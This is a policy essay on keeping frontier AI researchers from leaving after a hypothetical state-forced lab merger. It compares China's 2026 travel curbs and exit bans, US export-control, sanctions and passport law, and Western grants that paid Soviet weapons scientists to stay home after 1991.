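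Liang's comparison implies that he saved SMIC at least seven years, but the real gain was almost certainly smaller. In 2014, three years before SMIC hired him, China's government set a target of 14-nanometre production by 2020, and SMIC met it only a few months early. SMIC might well have missed the target without him, as state programmes often do, so a gain of one to three years is more plausible. SMIC remained roughly four years behind TSMC at both 14 and 7 nanometres. Liang did not close that gap, but he seems to have kept it from growing, which was valuable because TSMC kept improving.

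With Liang's help, Samsung overtook TSMC for a while, but SMIC did not, and equipment must explain a good part of the difference. Samsung could buy any machine it wanted, while the Dutch government, under American pressure, would not license the export to SMIC of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Liang wrote in his letter that development at 5 and 3 nanometres was waiting for one. Samsung was also a much stronger company to begin with.

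In 2013 Taiwan made stealing trade secrets a crime, with up to ten years in prison if the thief meant to use them abroad. In 2021 it told recruitment companies to stop advertising jobs in mainland China. In 2022 it created an offence of economic espionage involving "national core key technologies", with a maximum sentence of 12 years. People who work on such technologies with enough government funding now need official approval to travel to China, both during the job and for three years after they leave it.

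These laws might not have stopped Liang. TSMC paid for its own research, and he went first to South Korea, which the travel rule does not cover. Prosecutors first brought charges under the 2022 espionage offence in August 2025, against people accused of taking TSMC's secrets to benefit a Japanese equipment supplier.

### Canada, Europe, South Korea and the Gulf

A researcher who left a merged project for political reasons would probably consider an allied democracy before China, and several of these democracies are recruiting. The European Union has set aside €500 million, and scientists who move there can request up to €2 million on top of a normal grant to build a laboratory, according to 虎嗅网. A French scheme has funded 46 researchers, 41 of them from the United States. Canada announced C$1.7 billion in 2025 to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. These schemes mostly pay for university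 posts, which suit people who want to publish but don't come with frontier compute.

In March 2026, when some Europeans hoped that Anthropic might move to Europe after its quarrel with the Pentagon, Anton Leicht argued in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that this was impossible in the near term. Europe's public supercomputers, which are spread over several countries, have about 57,000 AI chips in total, whereas Anthropic was due to get about a million from Amazon alone. Even if all 57,000 were as fast as an H100 and did nothing else, they would need more than eight months for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Europe's planned AI "gigafactories" will not open before 2028.

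A lab that moved to Europe could not count on its American data centres either. Leicht expects Washington would use export controls to cut off remote access. He would rather see allies persuade American companies to build more of their infrastructure abroad over several years. Individual researchers can leave much more easily than a lab, because they have no stock market listing or power contracts to move, but they would arrive in countries with the same shortage of chips.

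South Korea is a partial exception. Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and to companies such as Samsung and Naver. KAIST, a Korean university, ranks third worldwide in Carnegie's list of institutions, and the country keeps 77 per cent of the top researchers who study there. But few Western researchers speak Korean.

The Gulf states have money and are getting chips. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, which the Saudi state owns, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 35,000 of these chips could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months, and a run of the illustrative 2026 size in two years. Abu Dhabi also has a university devoted to AI, with a laboratory in Silicon Valley. But exporting the chips requires a US licence,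 so a US government willing to force a merger could also refuse to supply anyone who hired the merged lab's former staff.

### Would someone who objects to state control choose a state programme?

A researcher who resigned to avoid working under a government would face more government control in China. A Hong Kong academic quoted by Skillen describes "unpleasant bureaucratic and political constraints" on university research there, and the authorities limit foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Semafor. In Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, the state backs most of the employers that have enough chips. Lieber did join a Chinese state institute, but only after a criminal conviction had ended his career at Harvard.

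Researchers with narrower objections might decide differently. Someone who objects to building weapons for the Pentagon, but not to governments in general, could join a Chinese company that makes consumer products and might not think of it as working for a state. She might not have to emigrate, since ByteDance has offices in San Jose and Seattle. Its recruiters at NeurIPS in San Diego spoke to candidates in English as well as Chinese.

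Political tension also changes who can move. Li, a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, expects founders and elite researchers to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). If Li is right, restrictions would mostly hold back people with ordinary experience, and the few who still moved would include those whose departure would most harm a merged project.

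Another researcher whose name is written Yao Shunyu in English, a physicist, left Anthropic in 2025. He attributed about 40 per cent of the decision to the company's hostile statements about China. He could very likely have found a good job in Beijing or Shenzhen, but he joined Google DeepMind. If a state merged the labs, a researcher with the same objection could no longer move from one to another.

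## China's 2026 exit bans on AI specialists and the American equivalents

After a merger, researchers who objected would have no other American lab to join, so the government might try to stop them from leaving the country. In 2026, China began requiring some leading AI researchers at private companies to get approval before travelling abroad. It also published rules that let officials stop citizens who break its export laws from leaving the country (an exit ban).

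The United States could very probably stop a frontier lab from moving abroad. It has much less power over a single researcher who takes only what she remembers, especially if she is an American citizen. It might not be able to keep her in the country, but it could make it a crime for her to work for a particular foreign lab.

### Travel approvals at Alibaba and DeepSeek

China has restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state companies for years. In 2025 officials told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but did not forbid it. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval for any trip abroad. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer.

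All of this came from unnamed sources. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) says that the industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions and that Reuters could not immediately confirm the report. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that the controls began at DeepSeek earlier in the year and that companies were asking top researchers to hand in their passports. Outsiders do not know how many people need approval or how often officials refuse it.

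### Meta's purchase of Manus

Two Chinese nationals founded Manus, an AI startup, in Beijing and later moved its headquarters to Singapore, partly to get around American investment restrictions. In December 2025 Meta moved to buy it for $2 billion, according to *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026). Chinese authorities investigated the deal and barred two of the founders from leaving China. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese trade-control body, dates the ban on the chief executive to March.

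In April China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, according to Lim and Loo's (2026) *China's new Jul 1 investment rules reshape firms' overseas expansion*. It told Meta to undo the deal. By late September Meta had begun to separate the two companies' operations and data, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). Meta can return software and customer records, but its engineers will remember whatever they learned from Manus's staff before the separation.

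Moving Manus's headquarters did not protect its founders, who were still Chinese citizens and within reach of the Chinese police. Bloomberg's sources said the wider travel controls were not necessarily connected with the company.

### The published rules

China announced its new exit and entry rules on 31 July, and they took effect on 15 September. A translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) shows that Article 4 allows exit bans on three grounds:

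| What the citizen has done | Who decides | How long the ban lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Served a short police detention for document fraud or an illegal border crossing | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security or interests | A national ministry or, after checks, a provincial government | Six months to three years after returning to China |
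| Broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another national ministry | No limit stated |

Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. They could probably use that exception in almost any case involving advanced AI.

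Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, read the technology ground narrowly. They say it lets officials stop someone from leaving only if she has broken a rule, not just because of her job or employer. They also say the regulation does not create a new system of exit approvals. If they are right, the approvals Bloomberg described must have another basis. It could be the older exit law, which lets ministries stop people who may endanger national security, or pressure through employers.

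Even on this narrow reading, a researcher could break the rules without taking any files. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether a conversation could count as an illegal technology transfer, and to check the export rules before an employee joins a foreign competitor.

Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, said the rules "legalize" border controls that China was already using without a legal basis, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). CISTEC, more neutrally, thinks they provide a clear basis for bans like the one on Manus's chief executive.

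On 28 September Bloomberg, again citing unnamed sources, reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). It was unclear whether this applied to the families of everyone under travel controls, and officials planned to add more people over time. Article 4 does not cover relatives. The likely purpose is to make emigration harder, because an executive on a business trip has a strong reason to return if his children are in Beijing.

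### What the controls have done so far

No exit ban on an AI specialist under the new technology rule seems to have become public by early December. This is weak evidence that none exist, because China does not announce exit bans and people often discover theirs only when they try to travel. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) cites a count by Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group in Spain, of some 136,000 court verdicts that imposed exit bans in 2025. But a ministry can impose technology bans without going to court, and the count would not include such bans. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP, in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), that outsiders will not know how widely China applies the rules until there are cases.

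Bloomberg suggested in May that the controls might force ambitious engineers to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. The logic is sound, because officials pick people who are already important, so a new graduate can still leave. But there is no evidence yet that more young engineers are leaving. In *The returnees*, Liu (2026) described a growing number of AI researchers going back to China, and a Financial Times writer argued in CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see better opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. Both articles came out before the September rules took effect.

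Evidence about founders and investors is mostly anecdotal. When China's new rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July, some entrepreneurs told Lim and Loo that the rules only formalised pressures they already faced. Beijing residents discussed getting new passports before 15 September, and an immigration agency there received more enquiries about New Zealand's visa for wealthy investors, but these people were not AI researchers. Prior cites an estimate that about $1 trillion left China in 2025, but that was before the 2026 controls. Nobody has yet shown that the travel controls are causing investors to avoid Chinese AI companies.

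Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, expects China's limits on skilled workers' travel to do more damage than its limits on moving money. She argues that a company can't easily replace an engineer who can't board a plane, or one who refuses a foreign posting for fear of an indefinite ban. Her forecast may apply better to battery makers with factories abroad than to AI labs.

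### Could an American lab leave?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that a president could easily stop a lab from moving abroad. To escape American control, the lab would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. Moving chips even to its own foreign data centre would count as an export, which the government could forbid. The president could also declare an emergency and block the lab's transactions with foreigners, and neither step would need a vote in Congress.

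Redwood thinks secrecy would be impossible. Chip smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier company would have to move millions. Banks, cloud providers and shipping companies that helped would also face penalties, and the government could press chipmakers not to sell the company replacement chips.

Blocking a lab's departure would also be easier than nationalising the lab, because a president generally can't seize private property without Congress. Redwood therefore expects that, before any nationalisation, export controls would already prevent labs from leaving. In that case, companies facing a forced merger could not bargain by threatening to move abroad.

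Little of this applies to one researcher. She does not need to move chips or money if her new employer already has them, and a single resignation attracts far less attention than a company's departure. Redwood concedes that its measures probably would not stop individuals from leaving with their own money, but says their expertise alone is probably not enough to compete with American companies.

That is a reasonable point about people who hope to rebuild a whole lab abroad, but their departure could still help a rival. A Chinese lab that hired a researcher from the merged project could reach a particular capability several months sooner, even if it remained behind the Americans.

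### Export controls on what people know

American export law covers knowledge. Under the Export Administration Regulations, controlled "technology" includes the information needed to develop or produce an item on the government's list. Explaining that information to a foreign colleague counts as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country, even if both people are in California, and it needs the same licence as sending the information to that country. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreigners for this purpose. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

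The US export control list has focused on chips and the equipment to make them, rather than on ways to train a language model. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that added the weights of the largest closed models, but not training methods, and four months later it announced that it would rescind the rule. The department could add training methods fairly quickly through the temporary procedure it used in January 2020 to control one kind of AI software for analysing satellite images.

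If the government listed training methods, however, the merged project would need licences for many of its own foreign staff. It might have to exclude those staff until the licences arrived, and some would presumably leave as a result. The law would also be hard to enforce abroad, because prosecutors would have to prove what a researcher had said in a meeting in Beijing. The regulations generally exempt information anyone can freely read, so a researcher might avoid them by publishing a method, though a secrecy agreement could still forbid publication.

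### Emergency powers and sanctions

Redwood's second legal tool, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, a phrase presidents have interpreted broadly. But Congress excluded ordinary travel costs from the act, so a president could use it to freeze a lab's bank account but not to stop a researcher from buying a plane ticket. Congress also excluded personal communications and informational materials such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on these exceptions when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

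Sanctions on her new employer would work better. If the Treasury put a Chinese lab on its main sanctions list, American citizens and permanent residents could not lawfully work for it anywhere in the world, and anyone who deliberately broke the rule could face up to 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department tried something similar in October 2022, when it began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China. Some American engineers and executives soon left Chinese chip companies.

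Sanctions would be useful mainly against a few labs in hostile countries. Washington could hardly impose them on Mistral, or on a new London lab backed by the British government. They would also do little to deter a Chinese citizen who planned to go home for good.

### Passports: Kent v. Dulles and Haig v. Agee

American citizens generally need a valid passport to leave the country, so the State Department could try to keep a researcher in the United States by revoking hers. The Supreme Court has ruled both for and against such attempts.

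The State Department refused a passport to the painter Rockwell Kent because he would not give a sworn statement about whether he had been a Communist. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled for Kent by five votes to four. The majority called the right to travel part of a citizen's constitutional liberty, but decided the case on the narrower ground that Congress had not authorised the department to refuse passports because of people's beliefs or associations.

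The court decided another case the same day, and its facts are closer to an AI researcher's situation. Weldon Bruce Dayton was a physicist who wanted to take a research job at the Tata Institute in Bombay. The department refused him a passport because it suspected he had links to the Rosenberg spy ring. His wife, Carol, had fled to Mexico with Alfred Sarant in 1950. Dayton won for the same reason as Kent.

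In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the State Department could revoke a passport when a citizen's activities abroad were likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living abroad, had announced a campaign to expose the agency's officers and agents, and the department revoked his passport in 1979. The court upheld the revocation and saw no conflict with *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), because the department was responding to Agee's conduct rather than his beliefs.

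A researcher who refuses to join the merged project and accepts a job in Paris falls somewhere between Kent and Agee. Her objection to the project is a belief, but the government would argue that it feared her conduct, namely teaching secret methods to a foreign lab. Agee had already exposed people, whereas she would only have changed jobs. A judge would probably want some evidence that she meant to reveal secrets. But judges often defer to the government on national security, and a lawsuit could take a year or more. Even if she won, many of the secrets she knew might be out of date by then.

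### Foreign researchers and visas

The government has more power to hold foreigners. Federal regulations still forbid a foreigner to leave if officials believe that she has information about national defence and security and is likely to disclose it to unauthorised people. An officer can give her a temporary order not to leave, and she then has 15 days to request a hearing. Officials used an earlier version of these rules to hold Qian Xuesen, but they seem to have rarely used them in recent decades. A private company's training method might not count as defence information, but it would be much easier to argue that it did once the company was part of a state project.

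US visa law, by contrast, pushes foreign researchers to leave. Someone on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. If every frontier lab had merged, a researcher who quit would find few other employers that could use her skills, so the law could force out the people the government most wanted to keep.

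Offering permanent residence to foreign researchers who quit the project would cost almost nothing and would probably keep many of them in the country. While they remained permanent residents, they would also be subject to American sanctions on working for particular labs.

### Would exit controls reduce leakage?

The best argument for exit controls is that tacit knowledge rarely spreads unless people move. Noncompetes and secrecy agreements have little force once a researcher is in a country that won't enforce them. Delaying a researcher's departure can also be enough. If her knowledge lost half its value every year, seven-eighths of that value would be gone by the end of a three-year ban. The American ban on Chinese scientists leaving the country kept about three-quarters of the people it covered there at least until the end of 1955.

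Controls on short trips might also help, since a researcher can reveal an algorithmic secret over dinner at a conference, though she can also reveal it by telephone. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a former employee of a missile design bureau whom Russia had barred from travelling abroad for about five years because he knew state secrets. He had wanted to visit his sick father in Germany. The court observed that he could have passed on what he knew without leaving the country. An exit ban is therefore better at containing skills that take months of shared work to teach than secrets that can be explained in a minute.

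A state can stop people from leaving without getting useful work from them. Stalin stopped Pyotr Kapitsa from returning to Cambridge but could not keep him on the committee that oversaw the Soviet bomb. This may not matter for leakage, because a researcher who spends three years teaching undergraduates in Ohio has not helped a rival. But it matters a great deal to a project that needs her, and an exit ban would probably make her colleagues less willing to work 80-hour weeks.

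Exit controls also discourage recruits, who may not want to move to a country they might be unable to leave. Suppose a country loses 30 leading researchers a year and attracts 100 from abroad, and exit controls would keep 20 of the 30. If the controls also deterred more than 20 of the recruits, the country would have fewer researchers than it would without them. The controls would have to deter somewhat more than 20 to leave the country worse off overall, because a researcher who joins a rival does more harm than one who never arrives.

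America would be taking a bigger risk here than China, because many more of its top AI researchers come from abroad. But China wants its emigrants to return, and some may hesitate if they expect to need permission for every later trip abroad.

A government would also have trouble introducing exit controls without warning. China announced its rules about six weeks before enforcing them. Congress would probably debate a similar law for months, and the researchers with the most offers abroad could leave before it passed.

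Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. ISHR (2026), a human-rights group, notes that states may breach it when they confiscate passports or impose travel bans on human-rights defenders. The treaty allows limits that are necessary for national security, but in 1999 the UN committee that interprets it said that a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because they know state secrets. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992, though American courts do not enforce it directly.

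Amnesty International's *EU action needed to end China’s exit bans targeting human rights defenders* (2026) objects that the Chinese rules rely on broad ideas of "national security" and sometimes let officials withhold their reasons. In September the State Department warned Americans about exit bans in China "without a fair and transparent process under the law", as Prior reports. If the US government barred researchers from leaving on the basis of secret evidence, foreign governments could issue a similar warning about the United States. American researchers already working in London or Toronto would then have good reason not to come home, even for a visit.

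## Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay at home after 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States and its allies tried to keep its weapons scientists at home by making it worthwhile to stay, rather than through an exit ban. By the end of 2017, one of their programmes had paid more than 76,000 scientists and engineers to do civilian research. Outsiders know of only a few weapons scientists who went to Iran, North Korea or the other states that Western governments feared. The grants probably helped, but nobody knows how much.

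Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay at home cost little because they badly needed money and most wanted to stay. Many frontier AI researchers are already rich, and some who refused to join a merged project would object to the project itself. A government that wanted to keep them would probably have to change the work as well as pay them.

### What governments feared

State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture. In the mid-1990s a mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month, by an estimate often given to the National Academies, and some institutes paid nothing for long periods. Between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists had worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or missiles, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report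 by Congress's auditors. Western officials worried that some would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq, North Korea or terrorists. In *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, Alessi and Lehman (1998) recalled fears of a "mass exodus" of weapons designers.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in November 1992 to found the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. Russia's parliament, which was in a power struggle with President Yeltsin, refused to consider the agreement, so the centre did not open until March 1994. A smaller centre in Kyiv began funding projects in 1995.

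### What the grants paid

Scientists applied in teams, through their institutes, with a proposal for civilian research. Their government had to approve the proposal and certify which team members had weapons experience. American reviewers then checked whether the science was good and whether the results could have a military use. They turned down a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. They generally rejected teams in which fewer than half the members were former senior weapons scientists. The average project received about $320,000 over 30 months.

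The centres paid the scientists directly, tax-free, into personal bank accounts. A senior weapons scientist received $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. But most did this work part time. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects worked on them for 100 days or fewer, earning at most about $2,200. They could spend the rest of their time on other research for their institutes, which in Russia could include nuclear weapons research. The centres' monitors had no right to ask what else they were doing.

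The American government also ran programmes of its own, and the financier George Soros paid for another:

| Programme | What it did | People it paid | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTC | Grants for civilian research | Over 76,000 by December 2017 | Over $1.2 billion in projects by then |
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (US Energy Department) | Research with American companies, meant to lead to private jobs | 16,770 by April 2007 | About $110 million by December 2000 |
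| Nuclear Cities Initiative (US Energy Department) | New jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities | None directly | About $16 million by December 2000 |
| Soros's emergency grants | $500 each to scientists who published regularly | Over 26,000 in 1993 | About $13 million |

ISTC's *Fact Sheets* put its total research grants at $569 million, which is about $7,500 a person over more than two decades.

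It is harder to tell whether the money reached the right people. By the end of 2000, American-funded projects at the two centres had employed about 9,700 senior weapons scientists, somewhere between an eighth and a third of the total. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the Americans had no access to some of the scientists who worried them most.

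The Energy Department's programme was less selective. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 of the programme's projects and found that 54 per cent of the 6,453 participants claimed no weapons experience. About 15 per cent were born in 1970 or later and were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Some institutes told the auditors they used the money to keep young scientists who might otherwise have moved to America or Western Europe.

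Lasting civilian jobs were scarce. The Energy Department credited one Russian institute with 350 jobs, but its officials could account for only 160, most of them part time. According to the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, managers preferred to count the people they had "engaged" rather than jobs, because it was easier and looked better to Congress. The Defense Department chose American partners by lowest bid, and many made cheap consumer goods, an arrangement one scientist compared to asking nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos to make nappies.

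### Ball and Gerber's survey

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) examines whether Western grants kept scientists away from Iran, which the number of grants cannot show. Deborah Ball worked at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber was a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2002 and 2003 they surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied and been refused, and 38 per cent had never applied.

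In answer to the main question, about 21 per cent of the scientists said they would consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field, though not necessarily on weapons. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing. Scientists who had done weapons research were no more or less willing than the rest.

Among those with a Western grant, 12 per cent would consider such a move, against 25 per cent of those without one. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing than those who had only Russian ones. Ball concluded in her lecture that "the programs work". (The published figures don't quite fit together. If half the sample had grants, 12 and 25 per cent average to about 18.5 per cent, so the 21 per cent may come from a slightly different question or group.)

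Most respondents felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their research, and a majority approved of restricting weapons researchers' right to work abroad. About 61 per cent said that Western money had encouraged Russian scientists to do more civilian work.

With about 300 people in each group, the gap between 12 and 25 per cent is too large to be due to chance. Allowing only for sampling error, the true difference is roughly 7 to 19 points. But the grants may not have caused it. Reviewers picked scientists with good proposals, who probably had better prospects at home or in the West anyway. Comparing the winners with rejected applicants would be fairer, but there were only about 70 of those, and the Wilson Center's summary combines them with people who never applied. The State Department's ISTC programme also paid for the survey, which gave grant holders a reason to give the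 answers the sponsor wanted.

Considering a move is also very different from making one. Suppose that 21 per cent of 30,000 senior scientists would have considered leaving and that one in a hundred of those left. That would be only 63 people, so the programmes paying scientists to stay could still look successful. But even a group that small could help a weapons programme a great deal if the people with the skills it needed joined it.

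The sample also missed some of the most important people. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy kept Ball and Gerber out of its institutes, which designed the country's nuclear weapons. By 2002, the scientists most eager to leave had also had a decade to do so.

### Better evidence from Soros's grants

Soros's emergency grants allow a stronger comparison. Anyone with three publications in leading journals since 1988 could claim $500, about a year's salary at the time. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2011) compared scientists who just qualified with otherwise very similar scientists who just missed. Among scientists near the cut-off, the grant raised the share still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by 40 percentage points, from a base of about 50 per cent.

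The grant had a much weaker effect on emigration. Ganguli found no significant change across the former Soviet Union, but in Moscow emigration fell by 32 points among those who stayed in science. A second grant, for the research teams of top scientists, seems to have made emigration easier, probably because it kept the team leaders productive enough to interest a foreign employer. The scientists studied were basic researchers, few of whom had probably built weapons, and Ganguli could trace emigrants only if they kept publishing. Even so, this evidence suggests that grants are better at keeping scientists in science than at keeping them from emigrating.

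The ISTC's slow start also suggests that most weapons scientists would have stayed without it, at least in the early 1990s. American-funded projects employed only 114 senior weapons scientists in 1994 and 333 in 1995. State funding for science had already fallen by three-quarters, yet there is no record of a mass exodus to Iran or North Korea in those years. The late 1990s are weaker evidence because, although institute officials remembered money being short then too, the projects were already employing thousands of senior scientists. By 2007, officials at 14 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO visited saw little danger of their scientists moving to such countries.

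### The scientists who left

Thousands of Soviet scientists did emigrate, mostly to the United States, Israel and Western Europe. Many of the particle physicists among them rose to leading posts and matched or surpassed their achievements in Russia, according to *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists* (2025). Ganguli found that American researchers benefited from the emigrants' arrival. After a Russian scientist moved to the United States, citations to his Soviet-era papers rose relative to citations to similar papers by colleagues who stayed. The papers were already available, so his presence must have made them easier to find, understand or trust.

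Much less is on record about weapons scientists. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that about 300 people left Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian agency that ran much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, for the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of one of its institutes, wrote that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992 because he was desperate for work. Nothing seems to have come of it. The New York Times reported in 1998 that at least five former bioweapons scientists had gone to work in Iran, but there is no public evidence that they gave it a usable weapon.

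North Korea may have gained more. In late 1992 Russian police stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were leaving for North Korea. North Korea later built a missile that closely resembles one from the same Soviet design bureau, which suggests that others may have got through. The North Korean missile failed in most of its flight tests in 2016.

Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for decades at a Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory, went to Iran in the mid-1990s. In 2011 international inspectors suspected he had helped Iran's weapons research, but he said he had worked on industrial diamonds. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) used the dispute to show how hard it is to decide who counts as a weapons scientist, let alone which ones would sell what they know.

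Some knowledge left without anyone emigrating. A grant that kept a scientist at his old institute did not stop him from teaching foreign students there. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that institutes at home were increasingly training foreign specialists. In July 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg, citing national security.

### Why bioweapons skills travelled badly

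Even the scientists who reached a hostile state may have been less useful to it than Western governments feared. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past programmes, including the Soviet and American ones, and concluded that a state can gather the right information and experts and still fail. She developed the argument in a 2014 book based partly on interviews with former participants.

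As with the laser that Collins studied, written records leave out a good deal, partly because researchers rarely note how they have adjusted standard procedures. Much of the missing knowledge is spread across a team, whose members each know one part and whom to ask about the others. A scientist who leaves alone takes only one part, which may not fit the people and equipment at the new workplace. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discusses similar research findings from ordinary companies, where knowledge moves from one organisation to another only when it is compatible with its new setting.

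Bad management also hurt both programmes. Secrecy and rigid planning led Soviet staff to concentrate on following the correct procedure, and sometimes to fake results, while repeated reorganisation weakened the American programme. The Soviet programme still produced weapons on an enormous scale, so a large, well-funded organisation can overcome a good deal of bad management. A few émigrés in a poor country would have had neither the staff nor the money to do the same.

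Eden asks whether these obstacles will last now that gene editing has made laboratory work faster and more precise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches at George Mason University, thinks they will, because new tools, including AI, require their own expertise (George Mason University, 2024).

AI skills are almost certainly easier to transfer than Soviet weapons skills were. Labs around the world use similar chips and software, and a researcher can rewrite a method in code that runs anywhere. xAI and Meta's new lab both assembled teams from several companies and built competitive models in under two years. But the point about teams still applies, so the managers of a merged project should worry more about ten close colleagues who resign together than about ten strangers who resign separately.

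The ISTC's grants paid teams to stay in their institutes, which may have preserved the groups that could build weapons. American reviewers weighed this risk before they approved a project.

### What would keep AI researchers

A government could easily afford to match the labs' pay for most staff. Paying each of 2,000 researchers an extra $1 million a year would cost $2 billion a year. That is more than the value of all the ISTC's projects in its first 25 years, but less than 2 per cent of what Meta planned to spend on data centres and other capital in 2026. Paying civil service salaries instead would needlessly give researchers a milder version of the grievance that Soviet scientists had.

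Money would do much less to keep a researcher who already has tens of millions of dollars and thinks the project is wrong. Fairly small grants were enough for the ISTC because its scientists wanted to stay. Alessi and Lehman wrote that it let people who preferred to remain at home do so with dignity. An AI researcher who objects to military uses might stay if the project's founding rules banned those uses, but she would need a way to check that managers followed the rules. A panel of elected staff who could see how the government used the models and report breaches to Congress might reassure her more than a promise from the project's director.

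Some researchers would refuse to join the merged lab on any terms, and the ISTC is a closer model for them. The state could pay them to do civilian research at a university, in medicine for example, but the grant would have to include chips. Giving one group 1,000 H100 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $17.5 million a year, so ten groups would cost $175 million a year. In return, the researchers could agree not to work for a foreign lab while the grant lasted. Ball and Gerber's respondents mostly accepted limits of that kind, although Russian weapons scientists were used to far stricter ones.

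Such grants would increase the risk of leakage. Researchers with 1,000 chips and good colleagues would keep up with frontier work, so their knowledge would stay valuable to a rival instead of going out of date. Soros's team grants also seem to have helped some scientists emigrate. Reviewers would struggle to separate civilian from military research, more so than with the rocket that could launch several satellites, because a better way to train a medical model is often a better way to train any model.

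The scheme would also have to start quickly. The ISTC opened 16 months after its founders signed the agreement, and scientists in the Energy Department's programme often waited three months to a year for their money. A leading AI researcher could have another job within days, so the government would need its offer ready when it announced the merger.
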